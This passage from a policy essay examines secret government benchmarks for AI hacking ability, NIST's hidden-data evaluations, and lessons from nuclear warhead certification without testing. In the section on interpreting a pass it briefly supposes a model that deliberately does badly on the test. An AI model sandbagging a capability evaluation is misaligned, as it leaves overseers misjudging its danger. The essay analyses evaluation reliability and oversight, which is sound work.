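A report on CAISI itself followed two days later, by which time the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions, so the details are uncertain. The centre was in a weak position to resist. It had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI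 agency we need* recounts that the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor resigned after about three months.

Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. The critics' worry matters more for judging the classified benchmark. A separate civilian centre with its own tests could have noticed if the NSA misjudged a model. If staff at both answer to the White House, agreement between them is weaker evidence, and a disagreement may never become public.

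### The case for secrecy

A realistic test of hacking has to use real weaknesses in software. The best ones are those that nobody has yet written about, since a model may have learnt the others in training. As with nuclear questions, publishing them would help attackers, and here it would also ruin the test. The NSA also hacks foreign computers, so its most realistic tasks may resemble its own methods. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts part of this argument in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, agreeing that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

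There are good reasons to hide the threshold too. If the exact threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and the score would no longer measure how dangerous the model was. A foreign government would also learn what level of hacking ability alarms the NSA. Thieves could use detailed scores to work out which model's weights were most worth stealing. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive because it identifies companies that hold a powerful model before its public release, and some of them will be easier to steal from than the developer.

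Finally, the scheme is voluntary, and developers might stop handing over unreleased products if their trade secrets or their customers' names became public.

This is a strong case for hiding the questions, the exact threshold and the names of the partners, but a much weaker one for hiding the framework. Under the order, the framework was supposed to set out how a developer approaches the government and what protections apply to its model. Most of that seems unlikely to help a hacker. The White House also told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. The more companies have a copy, the more likely it is that a determined foreign intelligence service has one too.

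### The case against it

Outsiders could check CAISI's earlier reports for mistakes. In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model whose developer had reported results roughly on a par with those of frontier American models. CAISI ran other tests, some with questions that were not public, and DeepSeek V4 did worse than the American models on several of them. Readers could compare the two sets of scores and ask which tests were the better guide. They could also ask whether an American agency had been fair to a Chinese company, which CAISI at least partly answered by explaining that it had committed to its tests beforehand and had not picked them for their results. If the NSA makes a mistake in its benchmark, outsiders will have no second set of figures to compare.

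The NSA also has its own interest in setting the threshold low, because developers will then be asked to hand over more models. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. But a director who wanted to please the White House might set the threshold high. Trump refused to sign an early draft of the order, which envisaged 90 days of access, because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Outsiders can't tell which of these pressures, if either, influenced the director's decision. The officials whom the director must consult all work for the same president, and the director does not need their agreement. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres as assessors.

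Favouritism would be as hard to detect as error. Protect Democracy notes that the administration has retaliated against an AI company before, and Gizmodo describes how the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Suppose two companies submit equally capable models and the government labels only one of them. The labelled company might suspect unfair treatment but could not prove it without its competitor's score, and the public would not know there was anything to suspect. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness would prevent.

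People who accept the government's security concerns can still object to how it handles them. In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on Anthropic. They argued that even justifiable interventions can do harm when the standards behind them are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (CyberScoop). They added that customers may turn to Chinese models if those seem more predictable to deploy (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

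Congress could reduce these problems without publishing anything dangerous, since its members and auditors can read classified material. But as Hickok points out, the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. On balance, the case against secrecy supports showing the NSA's questions to somebody with no stake in the results and publishing whatever does not help an attacker, but not publishing the questions themselves.

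### Hidden questions with published scores

On 24 July 2026, while the NSA and the others were finishing their classified benchmark, NIST, another part of the same government, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations give NIST a private set of data and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data without letting the developers see it. The main purpose is to prevent models from being trained on the test data, though NIST (2026) also wants to use data that its owners would rather not distribute. NIST plans eventually to have enough security to handle controlled unclassified information, which is government material that is sensitive but not classified.

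NIST keeps only the data private and promises to publish the task, the names of the dataset and the model, the metric (the formula for the score), the score and the uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials for each of the three tests so far, with a test plan that anyone can download. In one test, a model judges whether an image made from measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons, shows two dots, one or none. In another, it checks whether software has correctly identified variations in a stretch of human genome. In the third, it judges whether three frames of video show a public safety emergency.

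NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports that an example model had an average error rate of 0.5606 over 10,000 trials of the genome test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5492 to 0.5721. The metric gives equal weight to how often the model raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real error, so answering by coin toss would average 0.5. The whole interval is above 0.5, which means the model did worse than a coin toss and bad luck doesn't explain it. A reader who has never seen a question can therefore tell that something is wrong with the model, the way NIST put the question to it, or the answer key. An announcement that the model "did not meet the threshold" would not have revealed this.

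AITE is a small programme and does not test dangerous capabilities. The only results so far are for one model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on other tasks. The NSA could not simply copy NIST's leaderboard, because publishing a model's score for breaking into power stations could be harmful, unlike publishing its score for reading quantum dots.

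But CAISI's table for Kimi K3 was about hacking, and the government published it after the order. The NSA could object that Kimi K3 was a special case, because attackers could download the model and test it themselves. That is a reason to keep scores for unreleased models secret, but it is much weaker once a model is on sale, and it doesn't justify keeping the test method secret. Like NNSA, the NSA could safely publish the size of its test and how closely its graders agree. It could also publish the broad kinds of skill it tests and how long it lets a model try. And it could commit to a set of tests before seeing any results, as CAISI did, though it would have to give a copy of the tests to someone outside the agency so that the commitment could be checked.

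### What an outsider can infer from an outcome

A model in effect passes if the NSA finds it below the threshold and fails if it becomes a covered frontier model, though the order does not use the words "pass" and "fail". The government has no duty to announce either result, so the news will often come from the developer, who has more reason to announce a pass than a fail.

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often the benchmark misses a dangerous model. Suppose that an outsider starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help attackers. Call the miss rate m, and assume for simplicity that every harmless model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous after all is

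0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 1% if the benchmark misses one dangerous model in twenty, but only to 11% if it misses half of them. The NSA may have a fair idea of the miss rate, but an outsider has none and cannot justify much more confidence than a 50% miss rate would allow. The miss rate would be higher if the threshold were set too high or if a model deliberately did badly. A pass is no evidence about biological or nuclear weapons, whatever the miss rate.

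A fail is better evidence about a model's ability than a pass, because a test can easily overlook a skill, but a model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can. But outsiders do not know how much skill the label requires, and the order provides for testing the model's ability, not the safeguards the developer will put around it. There is also no step at which the government approves a covered model. A company that releases one after 30 days of government access may truthfully describe it as government-tested, but this does not mean that officials found it safe.

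Delays are hard to interpret. Before the order existed, Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos and give a preview to about 150 organisations so that they could repair their software first. Later in the year, the government made Anthropic suspend a model. Until somebody explains the reason, a customer who cannot get a model cannot tell whether the company chose to withhold it, the government intervened, or there was an ordinary technical problem. Releases on schedule are just as hard to interpret. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 because it would let companies comply without delaying their models, so a model that comes out on time may have had a month of government testing or none.

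## How weapons approved without full tests turned out

The American weapons laboratories have twice had to vouch for warheads they could not explode, first from 1958 to 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing, and again since 1992. The earlier pause is better evidence of how far to trust experts without full tests, because testing then resumed and the experts found out where they had been wrong.

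### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Much of what the public knows about that period comes from *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), by three senior staff at Lawrence Livermore. They argued against tighter limits on testing, so they had a reason to bring up every failure. But they worked from classified records and named nearly all the warheads.

When the United States paused nuclear testing in 1958, it had 18 nuclear weapon designs in service and knew of no problem with any of them. By the time testing resumed in 1961, it had retired one design and added seven. Inspections and new tests then revealed that four of these 24 designs had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Ten more designs, some of which the laboratories had worked on during the pause, entered service by 1964, and five of them had such problems too. In total, nine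 of the 34 designs were affected, or about one in four.

The clearest failure was the W52, a warhead for an Army missile. In 1959, when it was almost ready for production, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people, and the laboratory had to switch to a safer conventional explosive. The moratorium ruled out a nuclear test of the new version, so the designers relied on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were confident enough in the result not to hurry to test it when the moratorium ended, and the W52 entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos tested it, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield, too little for the military to accept. Within three months the designers had changed the warhead again and tested it successfully.

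Another mistake affected many more types. An aged W45, which Livermore had developed partly during the moratorium, gave only half its expected yield, and so did an aged B43 bomb from Los Alamos. Five more Los Alamos designs turned out to have the same sensitivity to age. Scientists could measure quite easily how the materials changed over time, but they had misjudged how this would affect the explosion. Two rival laboratories had made this mistake in seven designs, so agreement between them had not protected against it.

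Experts found some faults without a nuclear explosion. Livermore could not run the tests needed to make the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, inherently safe in an accident, so it added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and checks on a sample of warheads showed that a large and growing share would have been duds. During the moratorium, scientists studying existing test data realised that the B28 bomb might not be safe in an accident, and an earlier test gave them enough information to move production to a safer design.

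### The Livermore dispute of 1987

In March 1987, five congressmen and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to let Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory, study whether past problems showed that the United States needed nuclear tests to find or correct faults in its warheads, or whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and remanufacture (rebuilding old warheads to the same design) would be enough. Batzel agreed to give Kidder the material he needed. He also announced that George Miller, who ran Livermore's defence work, would write a separate report. Public versions of both reports appeared in October.

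Miller, Brown and Alonso answered that testing was necessary. They listed 15 designs, out of the 41 that had entered service since 1958, that had needed nuclear tests afterwards to find or resolve a problem. They wrote that in three-quarters of these cases, only the continuing test programme had revealed the problem. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing had often cited and concluded that experience with them had "little if any relevance" to the warheads of 1987. He found that high confidence in the 1987 warheads was justified, and thought them robust enough that the laboratories could also rely on remanufactured copies without exploding one.

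The two sides had little quarrel over what had happened to each warhead. They differed more over what it proved, and part of that depends on what counts as a fault. The list of 15 includes some very different cases:

| Warhead | What happened | Had experts wrongly trusted an untested weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| W52 | Entered service after a redesign based on calculation; failed its first full test | Yes |
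| W45 | Gave half its expected yield when aged | Yes, for aged weapons |
| W80 | Passed non-nuclear tests in the cold, then failed a nuclear test in the cold | Yes, but the test came just before deployment |
| W68 | Gave less than the predicted yield after a rebuild, but still enough | The prediction was wrong, but the warhead was acceptable |
| W79 | Entered service with a shortfall that everyone knew about; a later test certified an improvement | No |

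The number of warheads that would have failed to meet military needs is much smaller than 15. A count meant to show how well experts predict performance should also include the W68, because its designers mispredicted its performance and in 1987 still could not explain why.

Supporters of a test ban argued that many of the failures came from deploying weapons without testing them thoroughly. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon was ever thoroughly tested. The laboratories usually exploded a given type fewer than ten times in its lifetime, too few to cover every temperature, age and storage condition. More importantly, the experts had thought each of these weapons adequately tested when they approved it. The W80 is their best example. Earlier nuclear tests had gone well, and non-nuclear tests at the lowest temperature had shown no problems, so the designers had good reason to expect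 success.

Remanufacturing warheads was the harder question. Miller's team argued that exact copies are impossible because suppliers close, materials vary from batch to batch, and workers know things that aren't in the written specifications. The W84, a cruise missile warhead, gave a lower yield than expected only three years after a test had certified the yield of the final development version, and no known change between the two versions explained the shortfall. This is strong evidence that yields can't be predicted exactly, but weaker evidence against Kidder, because a warhead with enough margin can fall short of its predicted yield and still work as intended.

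Miller and colleagues also expected scientists' judgement to decay without new tests, perhaps in as little as three to five years. Most problems had not needed a nuclear test to fix, which they attributed to judgement the scientists had learnt from earlier tests. A University of California advisory committee, whose members had received classified briefings, agreed that testing had been necessary to maintain confidence. The university managed both design laboratories, so the committee was not disinterested.

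### What reviewers concluded after testing ended

In 2002 a committee of outside experts largely agreed with Kidder. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, almost all the problems cited in the 1980s argument either could be corrected without nuclear tests or had arisen because the laboratories tested too little during development. All the failures had also occurred within three years of the weapons entering service, and the remaining weapons were long past that age.

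The committee's point about too little testing is not very reassuring, because people decided that the W52 and W80 had needed more tests only after those warheads failed. The experts who approved them had thought the testing sufficient. A reviewer can always explain a surprise this way afterwards, but that doesn't much help someone who has to decide beforehand whether the tests are enough. The committee's stronger point was that the United States no longer deploys new designs. All the warheads in service descend from designs that the laboratories had exploded, and the country had more than 1,000 tests to learn from.

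The committee judged that the United States could maintain confidence in these existing warheads without testing if it had enough money and skilled staff, inspected the warheads closely and changed them as little as possible. It thought nobody could certify new designs with the same confidence without testing.

Inspection now has to find most of the faults. Every two years, inspectors take apart 21 or 22 randomly chosen warheads of each type. The goal is a 90% chance of detecting any flaw that affects at least 10% of them. If exactly 10% have the flaw, the chance that 22 warheads picked at random are all sound is about

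0.9²² ≈ 0.098,

so inspectors will come across at least one bad warhead about 90% of the time. A rarer flaw escapes more easily. If it affects 5% of the warheads, the chance of missing it in one round is 0.95²², or about 32%, though later rounds offer further chances.

The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a flaw when they see it. Taking apart more W45s in the 1960s would not have helped, because the designers already understood how the parts aged and were wrong only about the consequences of that ageing. A mistake in the theory affects every warhead of a type and may leave nothing unusual for an inspector to see. The laboratories have to catch such mistakes by calculation and experiment.

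Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), written by a second committee, found the country better able to maintain its warheads without tests than the first committee had expected. It reported "major successes in the discovery and resolution of significant stockpile issues". Research had also put the minimum life of the plutonium parts at 85 to 100 years, while the first committee had said only that estimates exceeded 50 years.

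The same review partly supports Miller's old warning about copies. When the plants had to make a material called Fogbank again for the W76 warhead, production went badly at first, and it took a lot of work, lasting until 2008, to recertify the process. The government let spending on inspection fall from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009 before raising it again. If inspectors find fewer faults in years when spending is lower, it may be because they inspected less.

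### The argument today

George Miller has since changed his mind. As late as 1992, he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), he concludes that the United States does not currently need nuclear tests to stay highly confident in its warheads. He points to computers ten million times more powerful than those of thirty years ago and to much better experiments. Simulations now explain many of the results that baffled designers in the testing era. Miller also says that most of the problems he described in 1987 are extremely unlikely to recur, which is close to what Kidder wrote at the time.

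Miller's reversal carries more weight than the opinion of someone who had always opposed testing, but he helped to create the stewardship programme and directed Livermore from 2006, so he is also defending his own work. He now writes that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because there were never enough tests and experts always had to make judgements. In 1987 he called tests "the final arbiters" of those judgements. Both statements can be true, but the laboratories lost that final check in 1992. Miller also used to fear that judgement would decay within a few years, and most of the designers with test experience must have retired by now. That fear deserves a fuller answer than his reply that difficult experiments, such as those on fusion at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, train people to question their assumptions.

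Miller was responding to Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who had argued two months earlier for a return to testing. Schneider compared stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without a test flight. The comparison fits a new warhead better than one whose design the laboratories exploded decades ago. It is harder to dismiss his charge that the laboratories' yearly certification is "a quasi-political exercise" around which vested interests have grown up. AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, published by the American diplomats' association, notes that the directors have certified the programme every year since 1996, most recently on 22 September 2025. One would expect thirty favourable answers if the warheads were sound, but also if no director dared to answer differently. Miller, who took part in the reviews, describes them as intense, with rival teams examining every assumption,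 but outsiders cannot check his account.

Scheber makes a narrower criticism in *Responsive Infrastructure* (2025). He accepts that the laboratories are healthy in many ways, but thinks they depend too much on simulation and do too few experiments to learn where the simulations are wrong. An experienced designer once told him and a colleague, "The codes always lie." Another recommended about twelve a year of one important kind of large non-nuclear experiment. The laboratories carried out four in 2013 and seven in 2014, and the main Los Alamos facility for them carried out four in 2023. Scheber wants the country to be able to conduct a nuclear test within two years of a decision, though he does not call for an immediate one.

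Miller partly agrees about the danger. He names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories, and asks whether the people judging the warheads understand "what they know and what they don't know". He does not think a few demonstration explosions would fix this, because they would probably succeed and make people even more confident. He would prefer Congress to require a large outside review with access to all the secret evidence, and says the last one took place in 1999.

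Miller gives an example of how experts can express more confidence in public than they have in private. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that the National Ignition Facility was likely to ignite fusion fuel. A colleague told Miller that the committee's members had privately put the odds at 50/50. The facility succeeded in December 2022.

President Trump may yet resume nuclear testing. In October 2025 he announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to Lewis and Stein (2025) in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Department of Energy does that work, and later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, treats the announcement as an order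 to resume testing, whereas Kimball (2025), who heads the Arms Control Association, says only that Trump suggested he would give one. Preparations would take time. According to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, the Biden administration aimed to be able to test within 36 months of a decision.

No nuclear explosion was publicly known to have followed by the autumn of 2026. On 30 September, the NNSA set off a large underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). American officials suspect China of conducting such tests in secret, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive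 Testing* proposes that Congress make any return to testing depend on a certified technical need, which would prevent a president from ordering a test simply to respond to a rival.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

No American warhead is publicly known to have become unreliable for lack of testing since 1992, but the laboratories also knew of no problems with their weapons in 1958. The United States has not exploded a warhead since 1992 to check, so there are no full tests to count and the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

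The older record gives a rough idea of how many problems may go unseen without tests. If testing alone revealed the problem in three-quarters of Miller's 15 cases, then about 11 of 41 designs, or just over a quarter, had a problem that experts would otherwise have missed. That figure is probably far too high for today's warheads, because it comes from a period when designs changed quickly and includes faults that would not have stopped a weapon from working. The laboratories have since had decades to study a few designs they had already exploded. Their simulations can also reproduce many old results, although this is easier than predicting a new one, because the designers know the answer and can adjust the simulation until it fits. On the public evidence, confidence in a little-changed warhead looks reasonable. The case for confidence is weaker for a warhead that departs from the tested designs,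 and Miller says the programme is just beginning to consider designs that differ from them in some details.

People who evaluate AI models are more like the designers in 1961 than the weapons laboratories today. They have to judge a new model every few months, and they have no archive of a thousand full tests to check their forecasts against. They should expect some of their confident judgements to be wrong for reasons that nobody thought to test, and agreement between companies that build and test models in similar ways should not reassure them much. It is also not enough to say that no released model is known to have helped anyone build a weapon, unless someone can explain how such help would have been discovered. But unlike the weapons designers, evaluators can run a model as often as they like. Before each new test, they could write down the score they expect, or how long they expect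 the safeguards to hold against a new red team. They could then publish how often they were right, even if the questions stayed secret. This would give officials some basis for deciding how far to trust the same people's judgements about what nobody can test.

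## How weapons laboratories calculate confidence from simulation

Because the design laboratories can no longer test a warhead by exploding it, they calculate how far its performance should be from the point of failure, estimate how wrong they could be, and compare the two. They call this quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. Los Alamos and Livermore began developing it in 2001, and two of their senior managers outlined it in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006). The two managers wanted "rigorous, quantitative, and explicit criteria" for judging a warhead, and reasoning that outside reviewers could follow.

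Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to evaluate QMU. In the summary of its 2009 report, the council called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". The detailed chapters were more critical, and they show how much the laboratories' confidence depends on expert judgement as well as calculation.

### Gates, margins and uncertainties

Most American warheads explode in two stages. Conventional explosives compress the primary, whose nuclear explosion drives the more powerful secondary. If the primary releases too little energy, the secondary doesn't work properly and the weapon loses much of its yield.

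Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the method for NNSA in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, as members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. They compared this step to the ignition of fuel in a petrol engine. Once the spark is strong enough to burn the fuel, a stronger one adds almost no power, but if the spark is slightly too weak, the cylinder produces none. Weapons designers call such a sudden drop in performance a cliff.

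A performance gate is the range of values that some quantity, such as the primary's yield, must reach for the weapon to work. The threshold is the edge of that range. In the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the simplest calculation for a gate needs four estimates:

- V, the best estimate of the performance, at the low end of the range in which the weapon should operate
- T, the best estimate of the threshold
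- U1, how far the true performance could be below V
- U2, how far the true threshold could be above T

The margin is M = V − T, and the total uncertainty is U = U1 + U2. In the worst case that the experts find credible, the performance is only V − U1 and the threshold is as high as T + U2. The gap between them is

(V − U1) − (T + U2) = M − U.

If M/U is greater than 1, the weapon still passes the gate in that worst case.

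In an invented example, a primary has an estimated yield of 10 units and drives a secondary that needs 7, so the margin (M) is 3. If the yield could be 0.6 lower than estimated and the threshold 0.4 higher, the uncertainty (U) is 1.0 and M/U is 3. In the worst credible case, the primary yields 9.4 units and the secondary needs 7.4.

Suppose scientists discover that one of the primary's materials ages less predictably than they thought, and U1 doubles to 1.2. U rises to 1.6 and M/U falls to about 1.9, although the warhead is the same and the best estimate of its yield is still 10. To get the ratio back to 3, the laboratory would have to raise the margin to 4.8 or learn enough about the material to bring the uncertainty back down.

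The laboratories want M/U to be well above 1 because U is an estimate, made with approximations and with some factors left out, and the true error could be larger. For example, if U2 were one standard deviation of a bell curve, there would be about a 16% chance that the true threshold was higher than T + U2. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for newcomers at Livermore, treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence. If the ratio is below 2, it advises further study of both M and U, because a revision could take the ratio below 1.

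### Where the numbers come from

*Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, by Diegert, Klenke and colleagues at Sandia (2007), lists experiments, tests, simulation and expert judgement as the sources of the numbers. Los Alamos and Livermore cannot test the nuclear parts in full, so they depend on simulation much more than Sandia does.

Analysts calculate the margin mainly with computer codes that simulate the explosion stage by stage. To estimate the uncertainty, they run a code many times with slightly different inputs, such as the mass of the primary's plutonium core, and see how much the yield changes. Some of the inputs come from non-nuclear experiments, including ones in which scientists hit weapon materials with shock waves from explosives and measure how the materials behave. Fusion experiments come closer to the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding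 weapon but do not reach them, so scientists still have to extrapolate.

The archive of more than 1,000 nuclear tests is the only source of data from complete nuclear explosions. It is less informative than its size suggests because most tests measured overall results such as yield. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) notes that only a few aimed to measure uncertainties in a particular part of the nuclear package. Eardley and colleagues thought the archive contained too little data for confident statistical analysis, and said that resuming tests would not change this.

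Experts make the remaining choices. They draw up a "watch list" of ways a warhead could fail, choose a quantity to measure for each, and decide at what value failure begins. According to Raboin, a typical warhead has about 100 functional requirements below the top level, and more than 500 characteristics can affect how well it meets them. Experts decide which of these are critical enough to analyse.

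Analysts' choices can change the ratio considerably. The National Research Council's committee said that varying more of the inputs will almost certainly widen the spread of results. A team that looks harder for uncertainty may therefore report a lower ratio than a team that overlooks some of it. The ratio can also rise without any change to the weapon. Raboin says that the ratios of older warheads have improved mostly because scientists understand the uncertainties better. Better understanding justifies more confidence, but only if the scientists have not left out an important source of error.

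### Checking a code against old tests

To check a code, analysts reconstruct how the laboratory built the device for a particular test, then simulate the explosion and compare the simulated yield with the recorded one. In a letter to NNSA, the National Academies (2009) described how they also simulate the measuring equipment to predict the trace that should have appeared on an oscilloscope during the test. They can then compare this prediction with the original trace, without relying on a decades-old interpretation of it.

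The work has uncovered mistakes in the test records, the original analysis and the codes. The two laboratories inferred yields differently from the radioactive products of an explosion, and in 2009 they were still trying to find out why. A "measured" yield is therefore partly a calculation. Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data remained in individuals' safes. The gaps were worst for the early tests, which are more likely to include the failures that would be most useful for locating cliffs.

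Agreement with an old test is also weaker evidence if designers adjusted the code to produce it. Goodwin and Juzaitis acknowledge that models from the testing era often contained "ad-hoc multipliers", numbers that designers chose to make the results match. In 2009 the codes still had four such adjustable numbers, which designers call knobs, each representing a process that nobody understood well enough to calculate. The National Research Council's committee considered them together the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

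A designer with four knobs can often make a code match four measurements even if the theory behind it is wrong. A real test of the code requires a fifth measurement that the designer did not use to set the knobs. Tuning can also hide a mistake by adding a second one that cancels it. Suppose that a code divides the weapon into pieces that are too large and therefore calculates a yield 10% too low. A designer who does not know this turns up a knob to raise the yield by 11%, and the result matches the old test. For a slightly different weapon, the large pieces might lower the calculated yield by only 2%, but the knob would still raise it by 11%, so the code would overstate the yield by about 9%.

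The committee found that the laboratories were exposed to this danger because they did not separately estimate the errors from dividing a weapon into pieces, from programming mistakes, or from crude models of processes too small for the code to simulate. These errors were mixed with errors in the physics, so when a simulation disagreed with a test, scientists could blame the wrong cause and spend years improving a part of the theory that was already right.

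Some physical processes were missing from the codes, including some that scientists already thought might be important. Varying the inputs can't reveal a missing process, because every run leaves it out. The committee also noticed an unstated assumption that an imperfect code is "somehow good at calculating sensitivities", meaning how strongly the result depends on each input. If the code has the wrong physics, the uncertainty calculated with it may also be wrong, and only comparison with data can show whether it is.

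The laboratories had some ways to make the comparison harder to pass. Livermore was trying to explain tests of many different primaries with one comprehensive model, which leaves less room to adjust the answer for each test. NNSA planned a similar exercise by 2010, requiring a consistent set of models to reproduce a representative group of old tests. The laboratories could also set the adjustable parameters using some tests and then predict others, but the predictions would not be truly blind, since designers have studied the archive for decades and know many of the results.

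New experiments avoid that weakness. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* suggests designing a non-nuclear experiment that should behave abnormally, then checking whether it does. This would be a strong check, because a designer who has only tuned a code to successful tests has little reason to trust its predictions near a performance cliff. But it would check only the part of the explosion that the experiment could reproduce.

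### One ratio with several meanings

Two laboratories could agree on every fact about a warhead and still report different ratios if they define uncertainty differently. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* found that in the 2007 annual assessment, Los Alamos reported uncertainty as two standard deviations and Livermore as one. With the same data, this difference alone would make Livermore's ratio twice as high.

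The laboratories also set the threshold at different points, Los Alamos where the weapon as a whole gave more than 80% of its yield and Livermore where it gave more than 90%. Livermore's stricter threshold reduced its margin, while its narrower definition of uncertainty raised its ratio of margin to uncertainty. A general who compared the ratios for a Los Alamos warhead and a Livermore one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

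The laboratories also had to choose how to combine uncertainties. The committee's simple formula adds U1 and U2, as if both errors would go the wrong way by their full amount. Raboin instead takes the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a smaller total, which is reasonable if the errors are independent but less so if the same faulty code produced both V and T, because one mistake could then affect both.

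If the uncertainties in the invented example are each one standard deviation, the choice of convention has this effect:

| How the laboratory reports U | M/U at first | M/U after U1 doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, added | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| One standard deviation, root of squares | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Two standard deviations, added | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Two standard deviations, root of squares | 2.1 | 1.2 |

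Eardley and colleagues used another convention. They subtracted the uncertainty from the margin before dividing, which lowers every ratio by 1.

These ratios are hard to convert reliably into probabilities of failure, because the results depend on the far ends of the error curves, where there are hardly any data. If both errors were independent and followed bell curves, the ratio of 4.2 would mean about one chance in 60,000 of failure, and 2.4 about one in 110. But Livermore uses the bell curve mainly for convenience, and Raboin warns that such analyses predict rare events poorly.

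GAO had found similar confusion in 2006. Goodwin and Juzaitis had required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" without defining the word. Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important way in which the W80 warhead could fail, but admitted that the science behind its method of combining uncertainties was limited. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio for the W76, partly because it feared that the Defense Department would think the method was more formal than it was.

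NNSA had also told Congress that QMU was 10% complete at the end of 2004 and would be 25% complete a year later. It could not show GAO how it had measured this. An NNSA official said the White House budget office required percentages, and admitted that they did not mean much.

NNSA replied that GAO had exaggerated the differences between the laboratories and given them too little credit for using QMU on real warheads. It said the two design laboratories were pursuing complementary approaches, and that an answer is more convincing when different methods lead to it. Livermore's officials made a similar argument. GAO revised its report to give the laboratories more credit, but still wanted them to write down a common method and explain their differences.

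NNSA's reply is a good defence of using different methods, but not of using different definitions. The National Research Council's committee made much the same distinction three years later, when it encouraged the laboratories to try different ways of estimating uncertainty but called their inconsistent definitions "unnecessary and confusing". It also reported seeing no organised attempt to compare the methods. Without such a comparison, the country gets little of the benefit that NNSA claimed for having two methods. The laboratories had set up a joint group to agree on definitions, but it had not finished its work.

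Another dispute was whether the ratios could be combined into one probability that the whole weapon would work. In 2004 NNSA's science advisers said they had seen no evidence of a method for doing this, even in principle. The laboratories answered that they did not try to, and instead checked that the margin was greater than the uncertainty at each gate separately.

Their caution is understandable. The same physics and codes apply to several of the gates, so the chances of passing each one are not independent and cannot simply be multiplied. If they were independent, a warhead with a 99% chance of passing each of ten gates would pass all ten only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). The military still needs a reliability figure for each weapon. Sandia can supply one for the parts it tests, but there are too few data for the nuclear package. According to Raboin, the package's reliability is therefore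 "asserted to be 1.0", or 100%.

### How close is close enough?

A simulation code that matches old tests is most trustworthy for weapons similar to those in the tests, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. This problem became pressing when NNSA planned the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design meant to enter service without a nuclear test. The National Research Council's committee judged that the plan could work in principle if the design was close enough to tested ones. However, the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness, and the committee admitted that it had no credible solution either.

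The committee advised that a design lying between two successful ones is safer than one lying beyond them, because interpolation is more reliable than extrapolation. The direction of a change matters as much as its size, since a large step away from a cliff may be safer than a small step towards one. The committee wanted M/U to be greater than about 3, and it suggested adapting statistical measures of distance to compare designs. The laboratories could check any proposed measure against past failures. For example, a measure that rated the W52 as close to its tested predecessors would be suspect, because the redesigned warhead failed its first full test.

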